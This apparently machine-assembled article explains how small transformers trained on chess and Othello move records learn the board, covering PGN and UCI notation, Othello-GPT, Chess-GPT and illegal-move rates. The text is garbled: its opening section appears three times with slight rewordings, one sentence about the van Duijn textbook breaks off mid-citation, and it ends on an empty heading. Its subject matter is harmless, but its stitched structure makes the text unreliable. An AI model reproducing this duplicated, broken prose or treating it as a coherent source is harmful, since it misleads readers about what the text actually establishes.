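# What transformers learn from chess and Othello game records

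## What a record of moves contains, and what it leaves out

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts how it continues. Chatbots run on transformers trained on text. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers on lists of moves from chess or Othello games, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. A short program can work out from any list of moves what is on every square and which moves are legal, so researchers can check what the network has learned against an exact answer, which they can't do for a network trained on ordinary text.

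Two recurring questions in this research are how far a network trained only on moves keeps track of the board and uses that information, and whether it can play better than the people whose games it learned from. The answers to both depend on what is in the training data. A move record, the written list of the moves of one game, contains much less than a spectator at the board would see.

### Othello

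Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are usually labelled a to h and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. The player must then flip every outflanked disc, in all directions. A player passes only when they have no legal move. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

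*Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of an Othello textbook, follows a game that begins f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5. Replaying those moves by the rules gives this:

| Move in the record | Player | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | Black | e5 | black |
| f6 | White | e5 | white |
| e6 | Black | e5 | black |
| f4 | White | e4, f5 | black |
| e3 | Black | e4 | black |
| c5 | White | d5, e5 | white |

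The record contains only the left-hand column. It leaves out all eight disc flips. The disc on e5 changed colour four times, but e5 does not appear in the record and cannot appear later, because that square was occupied before the game began.

An Othello record makes it easy to work out which squares are occupied. Discs never leave their squares, so a square is occupied if the record includes a move there or if it is one of the four in the centre. A disc's colour is harder to work out, since any later move that closes a line through its square may change it, even from several squares away. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, thinks this makes the Othello board much harder to compute than a chess board.

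These records also leave out passes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. The model's vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and none for a pass. When White has no legal move, two black moves appear in a row, and a reader has to follow the position to know who played the second.

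### Chess

Here is one chess opening in the two notations that researchers have used for training:

- PGN: `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6`
- UCI: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6`

PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is a plain-text format for storing games. Steven J. Edwards coordinated its standard, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A move consists of a letter for the piece (N for a knight, B for a bishop, nothing for a pawn) and the square where the piece lands, with an x for a capture. The starting square is usually omitted. If two knights could both reach f3, the player adds a letter or number to show which one moved, as in N5f3. FIDE, the international chess federation, sets this rule in *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*.

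UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is a protocol through which chess programs exchange moves with other software. A UCI move consists of a starting square and a destination. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), who use UCI for their chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that only promotion adds a letter, as in a7a8q, where a pawn moves from a7 to a8 and becomes a queen. Castling, check and checkmate have no symbols of their own. The protocol's specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, writes White's short castling as e1g1, which gives the king's squares but not the rook's jump from h1 to f1 in the same move.

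In PGN, White's fourth move is Bxc6, which shows that a bishop captured something on c6, but the reader has to go back to Black's second move to find that it was a knight. In UCI the same move is b5c6, which shows neither the capture nor that the moving piece was a bishop. PGN therefore contains some information about the position that UCI lacks, which matters when comparing models trained on one with models trained on the other. Neither notation records the position itself, and different records can lead to the same position, for example 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5.

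### The rules and the player

Two things decide the next entry in a record. The rules fix which moves are legal, and the player picks one of them.

In random games, a program chooses each move at random from the legal ones, so the only patterns in the record come from the rules. Black has four legal first moves in Othello, and over many random games each appears about a quarter of the time. A square that never follows a given sequence in those games is almost certainly illegal at that point.

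Records of human games mix the rules with the players' preferences, because people are trying to win. After 1.e4 e5 in chess, White's king can legally move to e2 but not to e3. Moving to e2 is a terrible move, so a collection of serious master games will contain neither. As Balogh and Jelasity point out, training a model to predict the next move in high-quality games gives it no way to separate illegal moves from bad ones. I expect this problem to be smaller in any large collection of amateur games, because amateurs play many bad legal moves and the records still contain no illegal ones.

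## What a record of moves contains, and what it leaves out

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts how it continues. Chatbots run on transformers trained on text. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers on the move sequences of chess or Othello games, without giving them a picture of the board or the rules. A short program can work out from any list of moves what stands on every square and which moves are legal. Researchers can therefore check what the network has learned against an exact answer, which they can't do for a network trained on ordinary text.

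Researchers in this area mainly ask to what extent a network trained only on moves keeps track of the board and uses that information, and whether it can play better than the people whose games it learned from. Both answers depend on what is in the training data. A move record, the written list of the moves of one game, contains much less than a spectator at the board would see.

### Othello

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the usual notation, the columns run from a to h and the rows from 1 to 8. Four discs start in the centre, black ones on d5 and e4 and white ones on d4 and e5. Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square where one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between it and another of the player's discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official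 rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. The player then turns over every outflanked disc in all directions, even when leaving one alone would be better. A player must move if a legal move exists and otherwise passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

*Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of an Othello textbook, follows a game that begins f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5. Replaying those moves by the rules gives this:

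| Move in the record | Player | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | Black | e5 | black |
| f6 | White | e5 | white |
| e6 | Black | e5 | black |
| f4 | White | e4, f5 | black |
| e3 | Black | e4 | black |
| c5 | White | d5, e5 | white |

The record contains only the left-hand column. The players turned discs over eight times, but the record includes none of those flips. The disc on e5 changed colour four times, yet e5 does not appear in the record and cannot appear later, because that square already held a disc when the game began.

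An Othello game record makes it easy to work out which squares are occupied. Discs never leave their squares, so a square is occupied if it appears in the record or is one of the four in the centre. A disc's colour is harder to work out because any later move that closes a line through its square may flip it, even from several squares away. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda thinks an Othello board is much harder to compute than a chess board.

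Othello records of this kind also omit passes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and none for a pass. When White has no legal move, two black moves appear in a row, and a reader can tell that Black played the second only by following the position.

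### Chess

Here is one chess opening in the two notations that researchers have used for training:

- PGN: `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6`
- UCI: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6`

PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is a plain-text format for storing games. Steven J. Edwards coordinated its standard, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A move consists of a letter for the piece (N for a knight, B for a bishop, nothing for a pawn) and the square where it lands, with an x for a capture. The starting square is usually omitted. If two knights could both reach f3, the player adds a letter or number to show which one moved, as in N5f3. This rule comes from *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* by FIDE, the international chess federation.

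UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is a protocol through which chess programs exchange moves with other software. A UCI move consists of a starting square and a destination. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), who use UCI for their chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that only promotion gets an extra letter, as in a7a8q, when a pawn moves from a7 to a8 and becomes a queen. Castling, check and checkmate have no symbols of their own. In the protocol's specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, White's short castling is e1g1, which records the king's move but not the rook's move from h1 to f1.

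White's fourth move is Bxc6 in PGN and b5c6 in UCI. Bxc6 shows that a bishop captured something on c6, but a reader has to go back to Black's second move to find that it was a knight. The UCI move gives only the two squares, so a reader can't tell from it that the piece was a bishop or that it captured anything. PGN moves thus include some information about the position that UCI moves leave out, which may affect comparisons between models trained on the two notations. Neither notation records the position itself, and different records can lead to the same position, as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 do.

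### The rules and the player

Two things decide the next entry in a record. The rules fix which moves are legal, and the player picks one of them.

In random games, a program picks each move at random from the legal ones, so any pattern in the record comes from the rules. Black has four legal first moves in Othello, and each opens about a quarter of the games in a large random sample. If a square never follows a given sequence of moves, no matter how many games are collected, it is almost certainly illegal to play there at that point.

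Records of human games reflect both the rules and the players' preferences, because people play to win. After 1.e4 e5 in chess, White's king can legally move to e2 but not to e3. Moving to e2 is so bad that serious master games contain hardly any examples of it, so a model trained only on those games has little basis for telling the two moves apart. Balogh and Jelasity argue that learning to predict the next move in high-quality games gives a model no way to separate illegal moves from bad ones. This should be less of a problem with amateur games, which contain many bad moves but no illegal ones.

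Preferences vary with strength, and chess players measure strength by ratings. On the Elo scale, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player with a 200-point advantage should average 0.76 per game. After each game the rating rises if the player did better than the formula predicts and falls if the player did worse. Glicko-2, the system of the chess site Lichess, also keeps an estimate of how uncertain each rating is. Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so a rating means something only within the pool of players that produced it. A 1500 on a website and a 1500 in a national federation may be quite different players.

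Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained Chess-GPT, a pair of transformers with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The database includes the players' ratings, but the models receive only the moves. Because strong and weak players move differently, the moves so far are evidence of the players' skill, and a model that uses this evidence can predict the next move better.

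### Next-token prediction and the transformer

During training, the model receives the beginning of a game record and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it repeats this many millions of times. Tokens are the units into which researchers divide the record. For Othello-GPT, a token is a whole move. For the chess models of Balogh and Jelasity, it is usually one square, so a move takes two tokens, or three with a promotion. For Chess-GPT, it is a single character, so Nf3 takes three tokens.

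The training program then looks up the token that came next in the actual game, takes the probability p that the model gave it, and computes the loss, −ln p, which is near zero when p is near 1. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. This procedure does not use a board, the rules or the result of the game. The names of the squares do not matter either, because the model receives each square only as an index, which does not show which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues, for example, list the four Othello opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, a mirror image of the official c4, d3, e6 and f5.

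On the opening move of random Othello games, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 squares has a loss of ln 60, about 4.09. Because the moves are chosen at random, the lowest average loss a model can reach is ln 4, about 1.39, which it gets by putting a quarter of its probability on each of the four legal squares. Later in the game, the lowest loss still requires an even spread over exactly the legal squares, but these depend on disc colours, which the record leaves out. A model would have about the same loss whether it worked out the board from the moves or relied on many rules of thumb that nearly always give the right answer.

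Inside the model, each token has its own vector, a list of 512 numbers in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT. This vector is the token's residual stream. For the move c5 it begins as a vector that stands for that square (plus its place in the sequence) and has nothing in it about the rest of the game. It then passes through the layers one by one, and each layer adds to it in two steps:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

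x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

An attention head takes a weighted average of information from only the current and earlier tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the sum is low, the neuron's output stays near zero. Otherwise, the neuron adds its own vector, scaled by the strength of its response. Nanda describes a neuron in Othello-GPT that seems to respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player to move, with rows numbered from 0. These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into 60 scores, and the scores into probabilities for the next move.

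A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. Training fixes the weights, but the activations differ from game to game, so if the model stores the current board position anywhere, it must be in the activations.

### What "the model has a world model" can mean

Researchers often say that a transformer has a "world model", meaning in this case a model of the board. The phrase covers three claims: that the board can be decoded from the activations, that the transformer uses this representation to choose moves, and that the representation stays correct in every game. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, so later sections cover them in turn.

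Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define precisely when a world model can be decoded from a network. They split the network into a part f₁, which turns the record x into activations, and a part f₂, which turns activations into a prediction. The activations contain a world model if some function g, from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand, recovers the state of the world from them, so that g(f₁(x)) approximately equals the board after x. In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. It must be simple because a powerful enough g could replay the game by itself. They add that the model has *learned* the board only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from x. In Othello, the colour of a disc meets this condition, but whether a square is full does not, because a simple function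 can determine that from the record. Their definition does not require the network to be able to simulate the effect of a move, though other writers expect this of a world model.

A model may not use the board even when researchers can decode it from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of activations with two parts, where one part encodes the board and the rest of the network reads only the other part. To rule this out, researchers change the encoded board while the model runs (an intervention) and check whether the model's moves change to match.

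*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 

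## What a record of moves contains, and what it leaves out

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts how it continues. Chatbots run on transformers trained on text. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have trained small transformers on the sequences of moves in chess or Othello games, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. A short program can work out from any list of moves what stands on every square and which moves are legal. Researchers can therefore check what the network has learned against an exact answer, which doesn't exist for a network trained on ordinary text.

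Researchers in this area ask how far a network trained only on moves keeps track of the board and uses it, and whether it can play better than the people whose games it learned from. Both answers depend on what is in the training data. A move record, the written list of one game's moves, contains much less than a spectator at the board would see.

### Othello

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are labelled a to h and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that at least one enemy disc lies in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this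 outflanking. The player must then turn over every outflanked disc in all directions. Players pass only when they have no legal move. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

*Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of an Othello textbook, follows a game that begins f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5. Replaying those moves by the rules gives this:

| Move in the record | Player | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
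|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | Black | e5 | black |
| f6 | White | e5 | white |
| e6 | Black | e5 | black |
| f4 | White | e4, f5 | black |
| e3 | Black | e4 | black |
| c5 | White | d5, e5 | white |

The record contains only the left-hand column. It leaves out all eight disc flips. The disc on e5 changed colour four times, but e5 does not appear in the record and cannot appear later, because that square was occupied before the game began.

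The record makes it easy to tell which squares are occupied. An Othello disc never leaves its square, so a square is occupied if it has appeared in the record or is one of the four in the centre. A disc's colour is harder to recover, since any later move that closes a line through its square may change it, even from several squares away. Nanda thinks the Othello board is much harder to compute than a chess board (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*).

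Othello move records also omit passes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and none for a pass. When White has no legal move, the record shows two black moves in a row, and only someone who has followed the position can tell that Black also played the second.

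### Chess

Here is one chess opening in the two notations that researchers have used for training:

- PGN: `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6`
- UCI: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6`

PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is a plain-text format for storing games. Steven J. Edwards coordinated its standard, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A move consists of a letter for the piece (N for a knight, B for a bishop, nothing for a pawn) and the square where the piece lands, with an x for a capture. It usually omits the square the piece came from. If two knights could both reach f3, the player adds a letter or number to show which one moved, as in N5f3. This rule appears in *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, from the international chess federation, FIDE.

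The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) is a protocol through which chess programs exchange moves with other software. It writes a move as a starting square and a destination. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), which uses UCI for its chess models, points out that only promotion adds a letter, so a7a8q means that a pawn moves from a7 to a8 and becomes a queen. Castling, check and checkmate have no special symbols. The protocol's specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, writes White's short castling as e1g1, which records the king's move but not the rook's move from h1 to f1.

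White's fourth move is Bxc6 in PGN and b5c6 in UCI. From Bxc6, a reader learns that a bishop captured something on c6, but has to go back to Black's second move to find that it was a knight. From b5c6 alone, the reader cannot tell that the move was a capture or that a bishop made it. PGN therefore contains some information about the position that UCI lacks, which is worth remembering when comparing models trained on different notations. Neither notation records the position itself. Different move orders can also lead to the same position, as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 do.

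### The rules and the player

Two things decide the next entry in a record. The rules fix which moves are legal, and the player picks one of them.

In random games, a program picks each move at random from the legal ones, so the only patterns in the record come from the rules. Black has four legal first moves in Othello, and over many games Black opens with each about a quarter of the time. A move that never follows a given sequence, however many games one collects, is almost certainly illegal there.

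Records of human games reflect both the rules and the players' preferences, because people play to win. After 1.e4 e5 in chess, White's king may legally move to e2 but not to e3. Moving to e2 is so bad that a collection of serious master games will contain hardly any examples of it, so the two moves look much the same to a model trained only on those games. Balogh and Jelasity argue that learning to predict the next entry in high-quality game records gives a model no way to separate illegal moves from bad ones. The difficulty should be smaller with amateur games, because amateurs play plenty of bad legal moves and their records still contain no illegal ones.

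Preferences vary with strength, and chess players measure strength by ratings. On the Elo scale, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player with a 200-point advantage should average 0.76 per game. After each game the rating rises if the player did better than the formula predicts and falls if the player did worse. Glicko-2, the system of the chess site Lichess, also keeps an estimate of how uncertain each rating is. Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so a rating means something only within the pool of players that produced it. A 1500 on a website and a 1500 in a national federation may be quite different players.

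Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained Chess-GPT, a pair of transformers with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The database includes the players' ratings, but the models receive only the moves. Still, strong and weak players move differently, so the moves so far are evidence of the players' skill, and a model that uses this evidence can predict the next move better.

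### Next-token prediction and the transformer

The model is trained on one task, repeated many millions of times. Given the beginning of a record, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units into which the researchers divide the record. In Othello-GPT, a token is a whole move. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, it is usually one square, so a move takes two tokens, or three with a promotion. In Chess-GPT, it is a single character, so Nf3 takes three tokens.

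The training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next in the actual game and computes the loss, −ln p, which is near zero when p is near 1. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure involves a board, a rule or the result of the game. The names of the squares do not matter either. Li and colleagues list the four Othello openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, a mirror image of the official c4, d3, e6 and f5, but their model receives each square only as an index, with no indication of which squares are neighbours.

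On the opening move of random Othello games, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 squares has a loss of ln 60, about 4.09. The lowest possible average loss is ln 4, about 1.39, which a model reaches by putting a quarter on each of the four legal squares, because the move is chosen from them at random. To reach the lowest possible loss later in the game, a model has to spread its probability evenly over exactly the legal squares, which depend on disc colours that the record doesn't contain. It might work out the state of the board, or it might use many rules of thumb that are nearly always right, and its loss would be about the same with either method.

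Inside the model, each token has its own vector, a list of 512 numbers in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT. This vector is the token's residual stream. For the move c5 it begins as little more than a label for that square, with nothing in it about the rest of the game. It then passes through the layers one by one, and each layer adds to it in two steps:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

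x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. Each attention head gives a weight to every token from the start of the record up to the current one, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors to the current token's vector. It cannot use later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. If the sum is low, the neuron stays near zero. Otherwise, it adds a vector of its own, scaled to the strength of its response. Nanda describes a neuron in Othello-GPT that seems to respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player to move, with rows numbered from 0. These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. After the last layer, a final step turns the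 vector into 60 scores and the scores into probabilities for the next move.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it runs. Training fixes the weights, but the activations differ from game to game, so if the model stores a board for the current game, it must do so in the activations.

### What "the model has a world model" can mean

Researchers often say that a transformer has a "world model", where the world is the board. The phrase covers three claims: that one can decode the board from the model's activations, that the model uses this representation of the board to choose its moves, and that the representation stays correct in every game. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Later sections cover the evidence for each in turn.

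*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in terms of decoding. It splits the network into a part f₁, which turns the record x into activations, and a part f₂, which turns activations into a prediction. The activations contain a world model if some function g, from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand, recovers the state of the world from them, so that g(f₁(x)) approximately equals the board after x. In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. The function must be simple because a powerful enough one could replay the game by itself. The network has *learned* the board only if, in addition, no equally simple function can recover it directly from x. In Othello, whether a square is occupied fails this condition because a simple function can read it from the record, but the colour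 of a disc passes. The definition does not require the network to be able to simulate the effect of a move, which other writers expect of a world model.

Even if the board can be decoded from a model's activations, the model may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of activations with two parts, where one part encodes the board and the rest of the model uses only the other. To rule this out, researchers change the board encoded in the activations while the model runs (an intervention) and check whether its moves change to fit.

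By the definitions in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a decodable board is a world model in the weak sense. A world model in the strong sense must also be coherent, be used by the model, and support generalisation to new situations. These requirements are better considered separately, because a model may well use its board in ordinary games and lose track of it in unusual ones.

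The hardest claim to support, by far, is that the board stays correct in every game. Balogh and Jelasity precisely define a behavioural version of this claim. A model is sound if, after any legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move, the move it chooses belongs to W(s), the set of legal continuations of s. Soundness concerns only the output, so a giant lookup table could be sound without containing anything like a board. An illegal move, however, shows that the board or the use of it failed somewhere. A model can be highly accurate on average and still be unsound. If 99.9% of its moves are legal and its errors are independent, a model that makes 40 moves per game will still break the rules in about one game in 25. A single illegal move refutes soundness, but testing more games without finding one can't prove it.

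## Training a model on games and checking that its moves are legal

Training a transformer on move records requires choosing the games, the notation, the size of the model and a test of what it has learned. Most researchers first test whether the model's moves are legal. They give it the beginning of a game it did not see in training, take the move it assigns the highest probability, and use a program to check that move against the rules.

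### Asking a chess model where a piece can go

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), first titled *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues took their games from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million good-quality chess games. They removed duplicates and very short or very long games, and drew training sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from the rest. Their main model has the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each token. They trained the weights from scratch, so the model had never processed any English.

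They wrote the games in UCI and made each square a token, which allows a record to stop halfway through a move. Take this one:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

After six moves of a game, White's next move starts from f1, and the model has to predict where it ends. The piece on f1 is a bishop, which can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model's top prediction is g1, it has probably lost track of which kind of piece is on f1, because bishops never move sideways. If the top prediction is g2, it has probably lost track of the white pawn there. PGN doesn't allow such a precise test, because in the same position the letter B could refer to the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI for this reason.

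The tests used 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game (counting White's and Black's moves separately). No training game began with the moves that led to any of these positions. The tests left out pawns, whose moves are too limited to be interesting. In each position, the first test gave the model the starting square of the piece that the player moved next, and the second gave it the square of another piece that had a legal move. The last three columns below count the errors in the first test.

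| Training games | Legal, piece the player moved | Legal, another piece | Wrong movement for the piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the model almost stopped moving pieces in ways their type does not allow. Illegal moves that passed through blocked paths or exposed the king declined much more slowly. A model can identify the piece on f1 by following only that piece through the record, but it needs the positions of several pieces at once to check that a rook's path is clear or that a move does not expose the king. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may partly imitate its training games in these cases instead of learning a general procedure.

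To give the models a little information about the board, the researchers also inserted the letter of the moving piece before a random selection of moves during training. At test time they left these letters out of the game so far. With 15,000 training games, adding the letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000, it made no real difference (97.0% against 97.7%). The letters also allowed a more direct test, in which the model was given a game followed by N and had to produce the square of a knight that could move. The model trained on 200,000 games answered correctly in every test position when the letter matched the piece the player actually moved, and in 99.6% of positions when it was for another piece.

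A larger model helped only when there was enough data. A 24-layer version with vectors of 1,024 numbers did worse than the 12-layer one when trained on 15,000 games (67.8% legal) and slightly better when trained on 200,000 (98.2%). Restricting attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, lowered the score at every data size. A model that tracked the board perfectly would hardly need the older moves, because the current position almost entirely determines which moves are legal. The drop suggests that the model still relied on them.

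### Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT

Li and colleagues chose Othello over chess because its rules are simpler, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. Their championship set contains 140,526 human games from two Othello websites, and they used four fifths of these, about 112,000, for training. They also made a set of random games, with 20 million for training and almost 3.8 million for testing.

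Li and colleagues trained two copies of Othello-GPT, which has 8 attention heads per layer, one on championship games and one on random games. At every step of every test game, they checked whether the model's most probable next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy with random weights.

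Karvonen returned to chess with 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of Othello games from websites. The games are written in PGN, using 32 different characters. The model's input can be at most 1,023 characters long, which covers about 92 moves by each player. In longer games, the start of the record has to be cut off, and the model continues without the full history. The 8-layer model took 72 hours to train on a single graphics card, and the 16-layer model took 38 hours on four. Karvonen reports that 99.6% of the smaller model's moves are legal, and 99.8% of the larger one's.

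Almost all the weights of these models are in their layers. In this design, a layer with vectors of length d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention heads and 8d² in the MLP. Eight layers with d = 512 therefore have about 25 million weights, and 16 layers have about 50 million. All the models in the table are tiny by today's standards.

| Model | Training games | Tokens in the vocabulary | Layers, vector length | Weights | Illegal moves |
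|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model of 2021 | 15,000 human | 77 | 12, 768 | 85 million | 26.0% |
| Chess model of 2021 | 50,000 human | 77 | 12, 768 | 85 million | 7.1% |
| Chess model of 2021 | 200,000 human | 77 | 12, 768 | 85 million | 2.3% |
| Othello-GPT | none | 60 | 8, 512 | 25 million | 93.29% |
| Othello-GPT | about 112,000 human | 60 | 8, 512 | 25 million | 5.17% |
| Othello-GPT | 20 million random | 60 | 8, 512 | 25 million | 0.01% |
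| Chess-GPT | 16 million human | 32 | 8, 512 | 25 million | 0.4% |
| Chess-GPT | 16 million human | 32 | 16, 512 | 50 million | 0.2% |

The figures in the last column come from different tests, so comparing them requires some care. The 2021 models received the starting square and had to choose only the destination, but Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT had to produce a whole move. However, Toshniwal and colleagues tested only positions well into the game, while the Othello figures include the opening, when the record is short and there is little to track.

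Over 40 moves, if errors are independent, a model with an illegal-move rate of 0.4% will make at least one illegal move in about one game in seven, and a model with a rate of 0.2% will do so in about one in thirteen.

Another weakness of the test is that it checks only the most probable move, so a model can pass while giving a good deal of probability to illegal ones. Toshniwal and colleagues used a second measure, R-precision, to account for this. If a piece has R legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the model's R most probable squares that are legal. For the bishop on f1, R is 5, so a model with four legal squares among its top five would score 80%. The model trained on 200,000 games averaged 85.6%, well below the 97.7% for its first choice.

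### Ruling out memorisation

Li and colleagues tested whether their Othello model chose legal moves by storing its training games and copying the continuation. This already looked unlikely, since two random games usually diverge after a few moves. They retrained the model on 20 million new random games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The retrained model's error rate on games it could not have seen was 0.02%, against 0.01% for the original.

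Every missing game is a mirror image or rotation of a game that begins in one of the other three ways. This would not help a model that had only stored sequences, because the reflected game consists of different tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different move orders can lead to the same position, so some positions in the test games may also have come up in training. But the model receives only moves, and the test sequences were new.

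To check whether Chess-GPT was copying games from its training data, Karvonen compared a random sample of 100 games it had played with the 16 million games it was trained on. By the tenth turn, after 20 moves in total, none of the 100 matched any training game. Human players often repeat the same openings, so a model trained on their games can get through the first few moves by copying. It cannot copy the rest of the game, yet nearly all of its moves are legal.

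Neither check shows how the models produce legal moves. The checks rule out copying whole games, but a large set of rules of thumb could also produce mostly legal moves in new games. Karvonen considers it plausible that Chess-GPT tracks the board, and his probes recover the contents of 99.6% of squares from the larger model's activations. The next section discusses how much this figure proves.

### Moves that people do not play

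In the 2021 chess results, the model trained on 200,000 games chose an illegal destination 2.3% of the time when the prompt was the piece that the player actually moved, and 8.1% of the time when it was another piece in the same position. The rules are no harder for the other piece, but the training games contain fewer examples of players moving such a piece in similar positions.

Nearly all the extra errors were moves along a blocked path or moves that left the king in check. The model rarely moved a piece in a way its type does not allow (4 errors against 1). The king was the piece to be moved in about a third of the second set of prompts but only 13% of the first, because a king often has a legal move that no sensible player would make. Many of the errors were king moves. When the king was not in check, the model moved it to an illegal square in 31 of 296 prompts from the second set, against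 4 of 101 from the first, where the player had actually moved the king.

In one published example, Black's king is in check and the prompt is the square of Black's queen. The queen's only legal move is to c7, where White can capture it, but the model moved it to c6. A strong player would hardly ever choose the legal queen move, so the training games contain few examples like it.

Toshniwal and colleagues give the same explanation for the gap between R-precision and first-choice accuracy. The model learned from games in which people made moves for a reason, so it assigns low probability to legal moves that serve no purpose. This is correct behaviour for predicting human games, where such moves are improbable. It is a problem only for researchers who use the model's probabilities to judge whether it has learned the rules.

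### Too few games

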